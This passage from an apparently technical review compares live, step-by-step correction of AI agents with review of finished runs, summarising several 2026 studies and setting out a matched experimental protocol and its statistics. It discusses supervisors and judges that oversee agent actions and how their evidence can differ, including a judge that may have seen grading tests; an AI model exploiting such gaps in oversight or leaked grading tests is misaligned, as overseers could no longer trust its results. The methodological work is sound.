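| NL2Repo (building software) | 15.6 / 10.0 | 17.3 / 16.4 | 24.5 / 22.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 33.1 / 33.3 | 35.8 / 38.3 | 42.8 / 43.5 |
| Average | 35.1 / 33.7 | 38.9 / 38.9 | 45.4 / 45.6 |

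The averages are nearly equal, but the better method depended on the task. Whole-run selection did better in all six comparisons on web search, while step-by-step selection did better in five of the six on building software and tied in the sixth. This may be because finished answers to a search question are easy to compare, whereas a bad early decision about a program's structure can spoil everything built on it. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

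On four of the six benchmarks, the whole-run judge also saw only the final answers or code changes, while the step-by-step judge saw the agent's history. Whole-run selection might have scored higher if its judge had read the runs.

The results depended more on what the corrector was allowed to do than on when it judged. Sun and colleagues trained a model to spot unproductive steps and replace them before the agent carried them out. In one test, the same model could only give guidance, and the agent then wrote its own new step.

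| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with | BrowseComp | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| A corrector that gives guidance | 41.8 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| A corrector that replaces the step | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |

Replacing the step added 5.7 to 9.0 points compared with giving guidance. If a live corrector replaces actions and a late one only comments, an experimenter could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of timing.

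### Using both kinds of selection

In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested live and after-the-fact correction separately and together, in a small factorial design. Their agents, called TMAX, carried out command-line tasks, and each model acted as its own judge.

| Selection | TMAX-4B | TMAX-9B | TMAX-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Best of three runs | 34.7% | 55.1% | 73.5% |
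| Best of eight actions at each step | 41.5% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| Both | 39.8% | 61.2% | 77.6% |

For the two larger models, checking actions during a run and comparing finished runs worked almost equally well. Combining the methods raised the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate by 11.2 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, 5.1 and 4.8. Checking actions during a run therefore did not make comparing finished runs less useful. The smallest model judged finished runs poorly, and it did worse when choosing among three of them than when making one attempt.

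The methods had unequal budgets. Step-by-step selection needed one run in the environment, while whole-run selection needed three. But comparing every pair of eight actions takes 28 calls to the judge at each step, and the 9-billion-parameter judge generated about 126,000 tokens per run.

Kang and colleagues also report that step-by-step selection with a trained judge matched the best of five runs while using about a third of the tokens. That judge was trained on comparisons written by GPT-5.6 Sol, while the judge of whole runs had no such training, so the saving may come from better judgement.

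A better judge can have a large effect. The 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded 51.0 per cent of the time when it chose from a list of eight of its own actions at each step, and 68.0 per cent of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the same kind of list. Kang and colleagues did not report a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol chose among finished runs.

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared live and after-the-fact correction on 500 software repairs. Its step-by-step judge scores each proposed action against a list of criteria written for that repair.

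| Model | Method | Repairs completed | Minutes per repair | Environment executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Single run | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4B | Several whole runs | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4B | Step-by-step selection | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30B | Single run | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30B | Several whole runs | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| 30B | Step-by-step selection | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

Step-by-step selection scored 1.3 points higher than several whole runs with the larger model, or six or seven more repairs, and 0.5 points higher with the smaller one. The difference in environment executions was much clearer, since step-by-step selection used about a third as many.

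It is less clear that the judges were equal. Han and colleagues do not say whether the live judge also chose among the whole runs. They also list the test suite among the inputs used to write the criteria. If that suite included the tests used to grade the repair, the live judge had evidence that an ordinary live corrector would lack.

### When step-by-step selection pays

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, derive a condition for step-by-step selection to help. Let Q(h, a) be the agent's chance of success if it takes action a after prefix h and then continues without a judge. Let V(h) be its chance of success if it also chooses that action itself. For a set of proposed actions, define

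gain g(h) = average of the best Q(h, a) in the set − V(h),

error e(h) = average of the best Q(h, a) in the set − average Q(h, chosen action).

The gain minus the error is the average Q of the chosen action minus V(h), which is the improvement at that step. Selection therefore helps overall if the average gain exceeds the average error across the prefixes that the agent reaches with the judge's help.

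Suppose the refund agent has a 50 per cent chance of success when it picks its own search at step 12. The best of four proposed searches would raise that to 80 per cent on average, and the one the judge picks raises it to 65 per cent. The possible gain is 30 points, but the judge's error loses 15 of them, so selection adds 15. Selection helps as long as the judge's picks are better on average than the agent's own choice, even if they aren't always the best searches.

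More proposals increase the possible gain, but most of it may be lost if the judge is weak. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, going from four proposals to eight raised the success rate from 49.3 to 51.0 per cent when the agent was the judge, and from 64.6 to 68.0 per cent when GPT-5.6 Sol was.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the method on 89 command-line tasks, with judges more capable than the agents. With eight proposals per step, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate rose from 47.5 to 55.2 per cent and K2-Horizon-375B's from 73.3 to 76.7 per cent. The agents also finished in about half as many steps.

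Bhandari and colleagues compared selection during the run with a single unaided attempt, although selection used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many generated tokens across the settings they tried. With that many tokens, an agent could have made several complete attempts for the same judge to compare. The study did not test this alternative, so its gains show that the judge is useful, but not whether it is more useful during the run than afterward.

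One of their failed runs shows how a live judge can do harm. The task was to merge three sets of user data and label any conflicting values "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". The agent passed all four of its unaided attempts. With selection, five of its eight proposals used the right labels but wrote the program without running it. The judge, Kimi-K3, chose a proposal that also ran the program immediately but used the labels "a", "b" and "c". The agent later checked its work against its own wrong labels, found no problem and submitted it. A judge of finished runs could have compared this run with other completed ones, though it might also have accepted the agent's check.

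### Revising text before it is finished

In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the generator corrects itself. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, in any order. It normally cannot change a token after writing it. Zheng and colleagues trained models to replace earlier tokens while filling the remaining blanks, and varied when the replacing could start. The task was to solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K by writing short programs.

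| When the model may revise | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 19.0% |
| At any time | 26.5% |
| Once 60% of the positions are filled | 28.4% |
| Once 90% of the positions are filled | 30.6% |

Limiting a model to late revisions, instead of letting it revise at any time, raised accuracy by 4.1 points. Extra compute cannot explain the gain, because the model chooses its revisions in the same pass that fills the blanks. In a separate measurement, raising the threshold from 60 to 90 per cent cut the number of changed tokens per answer from 4.47 to 2.13.

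Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model makes early revisions before it has enough of the program to judge them. On average, half of the program's main body was still blank until about 87 per cent of the way through the process. Another possible explanation is that the model has a limited allowance of revisions, so early ones may leave fewer for later.

Delaying correction also helped in training. Accuracy was 30.6 per cent when the model practised corrections only in the late stages of an answer, compared with 12.5 per cent when it practised them at every stage. The settings for revision during use were the same in both cases.

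These results are not evidence that after-the-fact correction works better than live correction, because no arm revised a finished answer. Revision stops when the model fills the last blank, so even the 90 per cent setting is live correction. Later revisions also draw on more text than earlier ones, so the comparison varies both timing and available information.

The best time for a correction may depend on whether the corrector already has the answer or has to infer it from the work. This could explain why the results seem to conflict with those of Gulati and colleagues, whose agents generally did best when they received missing information early. Those agents' messages came from outside and were correct whenever they arrived, while the diffusion model has to infer its corrections from an unfinished program and may get them wrong if it makes them too early.

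### What each comparison held equal

The table includes three experiments from earlier sections that also come close to a matched comparison.

| Study | What it compared | What it matched | What it left unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale and Soulis | Live supervision and diagnosis of the finished run | Models, failed runs, one replacement action, placebo replays | View of the run, news of failure, choice of step, instructions, tokens |
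| Sun and colleagues | Choosing actions and choosing finished runs | Agent, tasks, judge, up to three candidates | The judge's evidence on four benchmarks, number of full runs |
| Kang and colleagues | Choosing actions, choosing finished runs, and both | Agent, tasks, untrained judge | Eight actions against three runs, number of full runs, tokens |
| Han and colleagues | Choosing actions and choosing finished runs | Agent, tasks | Environment executions, time, possibly the judge and its evidence |
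| Bhandari and colleagues | Choosing actions and a single unaided attempt | Agent, tasks, step-by-step format | Tokens, help from a stronger model; no choice among finished runs |
| Zheng and colleagues | Revision at any time and only late in generation | Task, compute per pass | Text available to the reviser, number of chances to revise; no revision of finished answers |
| Teo and colleagues | Teachers who saw a prefix and teachers with hindsight | Student, problems, one message | View of the work, knowledge of the answer, point of delivery |
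| Gulati and colleagues | Missing information delivered at different points | Agent, tasks, content of the message | Steps left for repairs; no delivery after the run |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Advice shown with an X-ray and after a first diagnosis | X-rays, advice | Radiologists, effort of reopening a case |

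## Assembling and analysing a complete matched experiment

An experiment that isolates timing needs to combine saved states, stored critiques, placebo replays and equal budgets, all of which are existing techniques. For the refund agent, the experiment runs in a simulated shop where the agent can cancel and reissue refunds until a final check.

### A protocol for the refund agent

The experimenter first chooses a correction point that depends only on the prefix. Here the point is after the agent has opened a compensation policy but before it has paid anyone, which is step 12 in the original example.

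Asking a model to read each finished run and mark the first mistake would be a poor substitute, because it uses hindsight and because the marked step may not be where the chance of success fell. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a programming agent from many points in 47 failed runs to measure how its chance of success changed. Four leading models also marked the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance fell most. The chance did not fall at all at 64 of the 95 marked steps the researchers tested.

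The procedure is:

1. Generate late-parcel cases at random and run the agent on each. Keep the first 700 that reach the correction point, however they might end.
2. Save the agent's history and the state of the shop.
3. Show the prefix to the corrector, which writes one critique or declines. Store the critique before any copy of the run continues.
4. Continue three copies from the saved state, one with the critique, one with a neutral request to check the work, and one with no message.
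5. When the copy with no message finishes, score it and save its final state. Continue four copies from there, one for each late arm in the table.
6. Score every ending with the program that checks the refunds.

Two snapshots per case are enough for this design. An experimenter testing several delivery times can follow Shen and colleagues, who saved the environment every 5 steps up to step 50 and every 10 after that. To start from a step between snapshots, they loaded the nearest earlier one and replayed the missing steps. They dropped any run whose outputs or files differed from the record, which left 70 of 94.

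| Arm | What the corrector sees | When the message arrives | What the agent can still change | Tokens for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | – | – | – | None |
| Live critique | Steps 1–12 | Step 12 | Everything from step 13 | Up to 7,000 |
| Early request to check | – | Step 12 | Everything from step 13 | Up to 7,000, for the agent's own checks |
| Held-back critique | Steps 1–12 | After the run | The finished case, by cancelling and reissuing | Up to 7,000 |
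| Late request to check | – | After the run | The finished case | Up to 7,000, for the agent's own checks |
| Full review | The whole run | After the run | The finished case | Up to 21,000 |
| Full review, told the outcome | The whole run and whether it passed | After the run | The finished case | Up to 21,000 |

The agent may take up to 70 steps in total in every arm and may stop early. The token figures assume 240 tokens per step, a correction point at step 12, finished runs of up to 70 steps and a critique of up to 4,000 tokens, including reasoning. The full reviews use more tokens because there is more to read, so the experimenter should report actual token use in each arm.

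Each effect is the difference between two arms:

| Effect | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Timing of the critique | Live critique − held-back critique |
| Content of the critique, early | Live critique − early request |
| Content of the critique, late | Held-back critique − late request |
| Being asked to check, early | Early request − no message |
| Being asked to check, late | Late request − no message |
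| Seeing the later steps | Full review − held-back critique |
| Knowing the outcome | Full review, told the outcome − full review |

The two requests to check use the same words and are included because any message might help more at one moment than at another. In an invented example, success is 64 per cent with the live critique, 56 with the held-back one, 51 with the early request and 54 with the late one. The timing effect for the critique is 8 points. The critique's content adds 13 points early and 2 late, a difference of 11, while a bare request to check works 3 points better late. *CUADebug* (2026) uses a related control for agents that operate a computer, in which the agent continues from a restored state with a list of its earlier actions but no diagnosis.

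When the corrector writes no critique, the live and held-back arms both take the score of the copy with no message. The experimenter also withholds the neutral requests, so that all four arms interrupt the same runs. These cases stay in the analysis with a timing effect of zero. If the corrector writes a critique in half the cases and early delivery adds 10 points there, the average gain across all cases is 5 points.

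### Why failed runs are not enough

Many studies of repair start from a collection of failures, which makes almost any correction look good. When Canale and Soulis restored their 62 stable failures at random steps and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded, compared with 3.5 per cent when they did so at the first irreversible action. Many of the random steps probably came before that action, when the agent could still read what it had missed.

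Placebo replays remove this chance recovery from the score, but they cannot reveal damage to successful runs, because the sample contains only failed ones. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A corrector that acted on such judgements could do considerable harm.

Leaving out successes also exaggerates the timing effect. In the five-arm example, the live corrector fixes 40 per cent of failures and the held-back critique fixes 24 per cent, so the effect among failures is 16 percentage points. Across all cases it is 8 points, because half of the cases would have succeeded without correction.

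Screening for stable failures reduces chance recovery but narrows the range of cases the result covers. Of Canale and Soulis's 792 attempts, 124 ended in a clean failure, and 62 of those passed both rounds of screening. The agent sometimes avoided the other 62 failures by itself, and a correction might work differently on them. Successful runs also had to succeed again in at least 80 per cent of placebo replays, and 24 of 65 did not. This screen removes fragile successes, which an unnecessary correction is most likely to spoil, and may partly explain why false alarms did so little harm in their shop.

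The two groups also came from different mixes of agents. Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the 25 successful control runs and none of the failures, so a supervisor could have guessed the outcome from an agent's style. Canale and Soulis found no sign of this. Supervisors intervened in 18 per cent of Qwen's successes and 8 per cent of those from weaker agents, the opposite of what such guessing would produce. Drawing both groups from the same agent would prevent supervisors from using differences between agents to guess the outcome.

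An experimenter can save money by concentrating on cases where the outcome is uncertain, provided the analysis corrects for it. Shen and colleagues ran their first agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It always succeeded on 77 and always failed on 28, and they drew their failures from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. If early correction added 10 points on such tasks and nothing elsewhere, the gain over the whole set would be

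10 × 21/150 = 1.4 points.

Recording each case's chance of selection lets the experimenter weight every group correctly. The sample must still include a few cases from the easy group, because damage would appear there.

### Runs that end before the correction

Only runs that last until step t can receive a correction there. This creates a survival bias in experiments that compare several delivery times.

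Suppose 40 of 100 refund cases are easy and finish by step 25, while the other 60 are hard and take longer. An agent that receives the note succeeds in 90 per cent of easy cases and 50 per cent of hard ones, regardless of when it arrives. A note at step 12 reaches all 100 cases, and 66 succeed. A note at step 28 reaches only the 60 hard cases, and 30 of them succeed, or 50 per cent. Comparing only the runs that received the note makes early delivery look 16 points better, though timing has no effect. If the short runs were instead those in which the agent gave up, the bias would favour late delivery.

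Limiting both arms to recordings that reach step 28 only partly solves the problem. A run may have lasted that long because something went wrong after step 12. A branch from step 28 starts after that failure, while a branch from step 12 may avoid it. Subtracting a placebo replay from the same step in each arm adjusts for the different starting points, but the result then applies only to runs that reach step 28.

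The contrast between live and held-back critiques avoids this bias. Every case enters at the correction point, and the held-back critique arrives when the run ends, whether that is at step 18 or step 60. The experimenter must not remove cases because of anything that happens after the branch. A run that reaches the step limit should keep the score the program gives it. While collecting failures, Canale and Soulis set aside 31 attempts that reached their limit, and 26 of those had completed the task.

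If the agent pays before reading any policy, the case never reaches the correction point. Excluding these cases does not bias the comparison, because they drop out before the arms separate. The experimenter should still report how many there were, since an early correction cannot help them under this protocol.

### Pairing and clustering

Each case appears in every arm, so the analysis should use the differences within cases. For case i, let dᵢ be its success rate in the live arm minus its rate in the held-back arm. Then

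timing effect = mean of d, standard error = (standard deviation of d)/√n,

where n is the number of cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired differences over comparing two overall averages. Cases that are easy or hard in both arms then add no noise to the comparison.

Repeated runs of one case are not independent. Five continuations of each of 700 cases give 3,500 endings per arm, but much less information than 3,500 separate cases would. If ρ is the correlation between repeated runs of the same case, k runs per case multiply the variance of an average by

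1 + (k − 1)ρ,

compared with the same number of independent runs. With k = 5 and ρ = 0.6 this is 3.4, and ignoring it makes the standard error 46 per cent too small. That is within the range that Messing found in typical evaluations of language models, 40 to 60 per cent, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Averaging the runs within each case first, as dᵢ does, avoids the mistake. If several cases are rewordings of one template, the template should be the unit. A cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole templates at random, with all their runs, and recalculates the effect each time. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results is the confidence interval.

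Canale and Soulis compute a p-value with a sign-flip test. If timing made no difference, each dᵢ would be as likely to be positive as negative. A computer therefore flips the signs of the dᵢ at random many times and counts how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

### Testing seven contrasts at once

With seven independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. Holm's method limits this chance to 5 per cent, even when the tests are not independent. The experimenter orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/7, the second with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

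The experimenter can also name the timing effect as the primary contrast in advance, test it at 5 per cent and apply Holm's method to the other six contrasts. The correction must cover every comparison made, not just the promising ones, as it does in the software that *evalci* (2026) presents. When Canale and Soulis compared how well 13 models diagnosed finished runs, none of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction.

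In a study of when to review an agent's tool calls, Sawarni and colleagues estimated effects for 49 groups of calls on a simulated phone but did not correct their intervals for multiple comparisons. Reviewing calls to one tool that builds timestamps raised the agent's score by 6.9 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 12.6. But even if review had no effect on any group, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero on average. The researchers reasonably treat their results as candidates for a separate trial.

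### Showing that timing makes no difference

A non-significant timing effect may mean that timing makes no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. An overseer who wants to move live checks to the end of a run therefore needs positive evidence that little would be lost.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a simple test for equivalence. Before the experiment, the researcher declares a margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". If the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin, the two methods are equivalent for that purpose. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −2 to +4 shows equivalence and one from −4 to +6 does not, although neither difference is statistically significant. By this standard, none of the three non-significant results in Canale and Soulis's live comparison shows that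 timing had no effect.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, which amounts to checking a 90 per cent interval. Singh also audited 16 published claims that compressing a model had left its performance essentially unchanged, and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

The overseer may only care whether late correction is worse than live correction, because the chance that it is better is no reason to keep the live checks. The overseer can then use a non-inferiority test to check only whether live correction could be more than 5 points better, without considering the other end of the interval.

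### How many cases the experiment needs

With one continuation per arm, the sample size depends mainly on how often the two arms disagree. Suppose they end differently in 20 per cent of cases, with live correction succeeding alone in 12.5 per cent and the held-back critique succeeding alone in 7.5. The timing effect is 5 points. If p is the rate of disagreement and δ the effect, the variance of d is p − δ², and the number of cases for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level is

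n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p − δ²)/δ² = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/0.0025 ≈ 620.

Power is the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Other values give:

| Timing effect | 10% of pairs disagree | 20% disagree | 30% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the disagreement rate. If 10 of 50 pilot cases disagree, the true rate could easily be 10 or 30 per cent, so it is safer to plan for the higher figure. Comparing the effect of timing for the critique with its effect for the neutral request takes about twice as many cases, because the comparison combines two noisy differences.

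Showing equivalence within 5 points takes slightly more cases than detecting a 5-point effect. If 20 per cent of pairs disagree and the true difference is zero, Singh's formula gives

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.20/0.0025 ≈ 495.

The power is only 60 per cent, not the 80 per cent Singh gives, because the interval can cross the margin at either end and the formula allows a 20 per cent chance of failure at each. Allowing 10 per cent at each end replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the required number of cases to about 685, which is why the protocol uses 700. If the true difference is 2 points, the nearer margin is only 3 points away and the experiment needs about 1,370 cases.

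Running more continuations per case reduces the noise, but adding new cases usually reduces it more efficiently. Canale and Soulis ran five continuations per correction and calculated that detecting a 5-point difference between two of their best models would take about 337 failed runs, or 1,685 continuations per model, compared with 620 in the example. The two settings differ in other ways, but a team that can generate cases at will has little reason to rerun the same ones. Extra continuations are more useful when cases are scarce.

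### When the environment cannot go back

A real shop can still randomise what happens next, even though it cannot return to step 12. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) presents a design for this, developed during research on phone apps that encourage healthier habits. At five moments each day, the researchers' app, HeartSteps, suggested a walk with 40 per cent probability, giving 210 random decisions per person over six weeks. The outcome was the number of steps walked in the hour after each decision.

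In the refund case, the shop would choose at random, before each payment or e-mail, whether a corrector reviews the action. Let A be 1 if it does and 0 if not, e the probability of a review and Y the final outcome. The estimated effect of a review is the average over decision points of

A × Y/e − (1 − A) × Y/(1 − e).

Dividing by the probabilities keeps the more common choice from counting more. Because the experimenter sets e, this works without a model of how the agent behaves. All decisions in a run share one outcome, so the run, not the decision, is the independent unit for the standard error.

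The result is the average effect of one review in the situations that arise under that schedule, with later reviews still random, and not the effect of reviewing everything. To estimate the effect of a fixed rule, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else, Sawarni and colleagues added a statistical model of how the effect of a review varies. They checked nine such rules by running each one 456 times. The model and the direct runs both showed a gain for all nine rules, and the direct result fell within the model's interval for eight.

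The survival problem also applies here. Klasnja and colleagues' app sent no suggestion to someone who was already walking, so people it had helped might drop out of later comparisons. The effect at each moment therefore applies only to people still available then. Likewise, a good early review may let the refund agent finish sooner, leaving harder cases at step 30. The random choice still gives a fair estimate at each step, but the difference between steps 12 and 30 reflects both the timing of the review and a change in the cases.

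This design is also less efficient for agents than for walkers. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 people would be enough to detect a small effect, partly because each person's behaviour can be compared across many occasions. A refund run, by contrast, has only one final outcome. The shop could measure an outcome closer to each decision, such as whether that refund was correct, but a correct refund does not guarantee that the whole case ends well.

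Randomised review does not isolate the effect of timing, because the corrector writes new feedback each time, so the content of the feedback can vary too. In a real shop, randomising when a stored critique arrives would not isolate the effect either, because a critique that arrives after a payment has been made cannot recover the money.

### What to fix in advance and what to publish

Before the first scored run, the experimenter should register:

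- the rule for generating cases and the correction point
- the models, prompts, budgets and neutral messages
- the primary contrast, the equivalence margin and the number of cases
- the treatment of crashes, missing answers and runs that reach the step limit
- the analysis, including which comparisons the correction covers.

Small scoring choices can change the result. In Canale and Soulis's test of finished runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash used up its budget without answering in 7 of 62 cases. Scoring those cases as zero put it fourth, at +47.1 points, while leaving them out would have put it first, at +53.1. Either rule is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the scores.

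Plans sometimes have to change. Shen and colleagues raised their limit on failed runs per task from two to three when too few tasks qualified, but did so before selecting any runs. Singh recorded each change as a dated amendment and reported which way the analyst's decisions had moved the main result.

The plan should also include a positive control, which tests whether the experiment can detect an effect known to exist. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an earlier method by Kaplan that used such controls. For the refund agent, an arm with the current policy in the original request would work as this control.

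The experimenter should publish the outcome of every case in every arm, not just the averages. In Singh's example, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5 per cent from wrong to right. Just as many outcomes could change in each direction when the average timing effect is near zero, and a shop might want to know which cases benefit from early correction.

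The release should also include the scoring program, because scoring choices can change the result. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting answers raised accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent on the same outputs. Other researchers also need the critiques, transcripts, random seeds and actual token counts. Canale and Soulis released their environment and code, but supply the recorded runs and continuations only on request. Companies can change the models they host, so it may be impossible to generate the same runs again.
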